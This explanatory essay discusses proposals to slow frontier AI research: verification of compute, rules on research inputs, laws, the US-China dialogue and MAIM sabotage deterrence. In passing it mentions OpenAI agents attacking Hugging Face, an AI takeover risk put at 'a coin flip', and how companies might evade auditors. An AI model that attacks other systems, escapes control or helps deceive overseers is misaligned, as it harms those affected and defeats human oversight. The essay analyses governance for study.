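Evaluators have so far received less access than promised. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that companies are admitting evaluators but not giving them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. The evaluators also can't stop a release. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

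Evaluators could support a conditional commitment just by reporting what they found, because rivals would respond to the reports. But evaluators would need a veto to stop a company that no longer cared how its rivals responded.

### What inspectors can see

Large computing sites are the easiest thing to verify because they draw enormous amounts of electricity, are visible from the air, and use advanced chips that only a few companies make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building on this with reports on how data centres are used and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Under the proposal, countries without certified regulation of frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips.

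It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A site that trains a new model can look much like one that serves customers. According to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missiles.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare a sample of these records with the training the company declared. If 1% of a site's chips were doing secret training, checking just 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this works only if inspectors know about the site and can trust the records.

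Staff are another source of evidence. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the July letter, suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company used its computing power, provided the penalties for cheating were harsh. A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Evidence from staff is less useful in a country where reporting such a project would be dangerous.

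Algorithmic progress is much harder to observe. A better training method may begin as a few lines of code, and researchers can test many ideas on a small fraction of a company's chips. Suppose developers halted large training runs for two years but kept improving their algorithms, so that each year the same result needed a third as much computing as the year before. After the halt, a run on the old chips would achieve what had previously taken nine times as many chips. AI capabilities could therefore jump suddenly even if inspectors had verified the halt perfectly.

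According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its pretrained models has improved and proposed using this as a pacing measure. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. If every developer reported it on the same hidden text, along with the computing used, inspectors could see improvements in pretraining before a model reached customers. They would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, which supplies much of a modern model's skill.

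Some people doubt that any measure will be good enough to enforce. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants humans to keep control, doesn't know a good way to set or implement a cap on the rate of progress.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project avoids some of this difficulty by proposing limits on the inputs to research, which are easier to count than progress. It describes four rules the American government could impose and recommends starting with the simplest.

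| Rule | What auditors would check | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| All computing goes to serving outside customers | That no chips are training or testing new models | Prepare training data in advance; let people keep improving efficiency |
| For example, at least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | The shares of computing | Learn from customers' data or buy AI-generated data from them |
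| AI research uses only models trained at least nine months ago | What newer models are working on | Present capability research as safety work or testing |
| Each company stays below a set level of estimated risk | The company's safety case | Mislead the assessors or put pressure on them |

The first rule amounts to a pause, and companies would keep earning money from the models they already had. The second leaves 5% of computing for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would produce capability gains worth another 5%. A company that had spent half its chips on capability research would therefore cut that effort by about four-fifths.

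Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the rule would require companies to publish the safety work. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay for the computing and give its rivals the results. But companies wouldn't want to publish work that revealed how their best models are built, and safety research that avoided revealing this might be less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, see what it produced, and raise it later.

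The nine-month rule targets the feedback from AI to AI research most directly. Researchers would be using a model nine months behind the best, so the rule's effect grows with the pace of progress. If that pace doubled, the nine-month gap would equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

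The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best rule in principle, because it would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. Its example is a limit of about 1% a month. Three companies that each ran that risk would together have about a 42% chance of disaster over 18 months. The AI Futures Project contrasts this alarming limit with American aviation rules, which limit the risk of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. If the transition took three years, the same monthly limit would allow the three companies a combined risk of 66%, so regulators would have to lower the limit as development slowed. The risk estimates would also depend on assessors' judgement about an event that has never happened.

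### Letting rivals use the model

Governments could also reduce the advantage of automating research first by requiring a developer that uses a new model internally to let researchers at rival companies buy access to it. A developer that built an excellent AI researcher would then help its competitors too, so it would gain less by hurrying. In the payoff example, the rule would lower the value of winning and raise the value of coming second.

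Such a rule would be fairly easy to check. Inspectors would need to confirm that rivals were getting the same model as the developer's own staff, at a reasonable price, but wouldn't have to measure progress or decide which models were dangerous. Outside safety researchers could also study the model, which matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, included a model that OpenAI was using only for research.

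However, the rule could easily backfire. In the short term it would speed up the companies that were behind, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among more contenders. In Burtsev's model, developers that learn from one another can also sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Companies would still have a reason to build better coding models, because these models earn a great deal of money. Sharing would probably work best alongside a limit on research, by making that limit easier to accept.

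### What a law could change

A law changes the choice for every company it covers. In the payoff example, the developer would stop only if it thought its rival was at least 55% likely to follow. A penalty of 3 for continuing would lower that threshold to about 32%. With a penalty above 7.2, the developer would stop even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't. The penalty would also push the rival towards stopping.

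Companies may also need a law before they can agree to pause. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic suggested. Amodei has asked the American government for an antitrust waiver. If a law ordered each company to slow down, they wouldn't need an agreement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines such a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account, reports that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's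 wait is 14 days, and the AI Futures Project's rule would set a wait of about nine months.

The law's effect would depend on the agency that enforced it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which a government agency, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway. With too few staff, CAISI would often miss the deadline.

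Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei has given no thought to controlling the officials who could order a halt, and that rules of this kind would protect the companies rich enough to help write them. A fixed wait for everyone would leave officials less room for favouritism than a risk limit, which is one reason to prefer it even though it is cruder.

Washington has mostly moved in the other direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions were building in late November, as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for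 a federal framework* that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI.

### The accord and the dialogue

The White House accord of September is the closest American companies have come to a joint commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

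Outside auditors could eventually let the signatories check on one another. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of research, so an auditor could approve a company's controls while its models improved faster every month.

The American dialogue with China is at an even earlier stage. It provides a channel for reporting AI incidents and a forum for talks, with another exchange due by November, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down. At the end of November, Amodei still described its results as a hotline and encouragement to cooperate further. The Institute for Progress recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability, which would be useful even if neither government wanted a slowdown yet.

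China's first response to pacing was hostile. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* treated it as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to limit China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate. Amodei compares a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is at the edge of what is possible.

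### Theft, and why security comes first

A slowdown among American companies would protect their lead only if nobody could steal their models. This worries Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who formerly led safety work at CAISI. In lectures that November, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He presents this estimate as a subjective judgement, since no model or past record could supply one.

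Suppose a company pauses because its newest model is dangerous, and a foreign state then steals the model. The company now has a close competitor that may be less careful, so it has much more to lose by staying paused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks a developer has some chance of protecting a model it keeps inside the company, but almost none if the model runs on cloud providers' chips around the world.

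Better security therefore makes a later pause more rational, and a company can improve its security without waiting for anyone else. But better security also makes the company harder for outsiders to watch, which makes embedded evaluators more important.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another by threat. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who soon afterwards went to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

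Suppose one state is about to hand its AI research over to AI. Its rival has reason for alarm, because the project might give the first state overwhelming power or escape everyone's control. The rival could respond with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and if those failed, it could attack power supplies or data centres. A state that expected this response would gain little by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

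The threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believes one has happened. Peter Wildeford also doubts, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter rivals.

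METR's experience supports Arnold. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, it could only place the acceleration within a wide range. A foreign spy agency would usually know less, and no single event marks when people stop directing the research. A nuclear power can also wait until it is attacked before retaliating, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to act before the superintelligence exists. That leaves less time to check the evidence, and a mistaken strike on another nuclear power's data centre could start a war.

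Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, with inspectors to check whether anyone has broken it. Without inspections, the threat of sabotage gives each state a reason to hide and disperse its computing, which would make a verified slowdown harder to arrange.

### The case against slowing

Trump objects that the United States would lose. He suggested further controls on AI in July but rejected Amodei's proposal in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On the day he signed the accord, he also promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

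The objection has some force against a long American halt but less against a delay of a few weeks or months, since Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project also argues that an American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects to the idea that a few cautious companies should set the terms. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said about AI and argued that people should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. Huang is not neutral, because Nvidia profits from the race by selling chips. But a conditional commitment also needs openness, and several of the AI companies that favour pacing are secretive about their research.

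A slowdown would have drawbacks. The ChinaTalk discussion covered the cancer cures that an 18-month pause might delay, and whether product liability could replace a pause. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harm they would have to pay for. It does much less to deter a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets, or one that makes lawsuits impossible.

Dean Ball fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to policy that penalises the ordinary use of AI in AI research and blocks progress in fields such as biomedicine. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he compares AI safety to a climate movement that began with concern about carbon emissions and came to treat energy use itself as a vice. He still supports regulation, including embedded evaluators, audits, disclosure of worrying incidents and laws that keep people in control of AI development.

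Ball's criticism is strongest against a total ban on using AI to build AI. The nine-month rule would still let researchers use older models, but it would bar them from using the newest one even for harmless work like fixing a bug. Exempting minor work would answer his objection, but each exemption would give companies another way to hide research.

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress could prevent an intelligence explosion. He writes in Noahpinion that halving the rate of progress might only delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but never a complete halt. He expects alignment research to fall behind immediately once an explosion began.

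Smith is right that a delay isn't prevention, but a waiting period also lengthens each round of feedback, so improvements compound more slowly. In Burtsev's model, if the effect of an improvement doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. Adding three months to each round would cut that to 16-fold. The value of the extra time depends on what researchers do with it before the fastest period starts.

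Smith also questions whether the explosion deserves so much attention. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady pace, with many of the same dangers. A government that took this seriously would set limits according to what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, without waiting for proof of recursive self-improvement. The limits would apply whether the progress came from AI researchers, human researchers or more chips.
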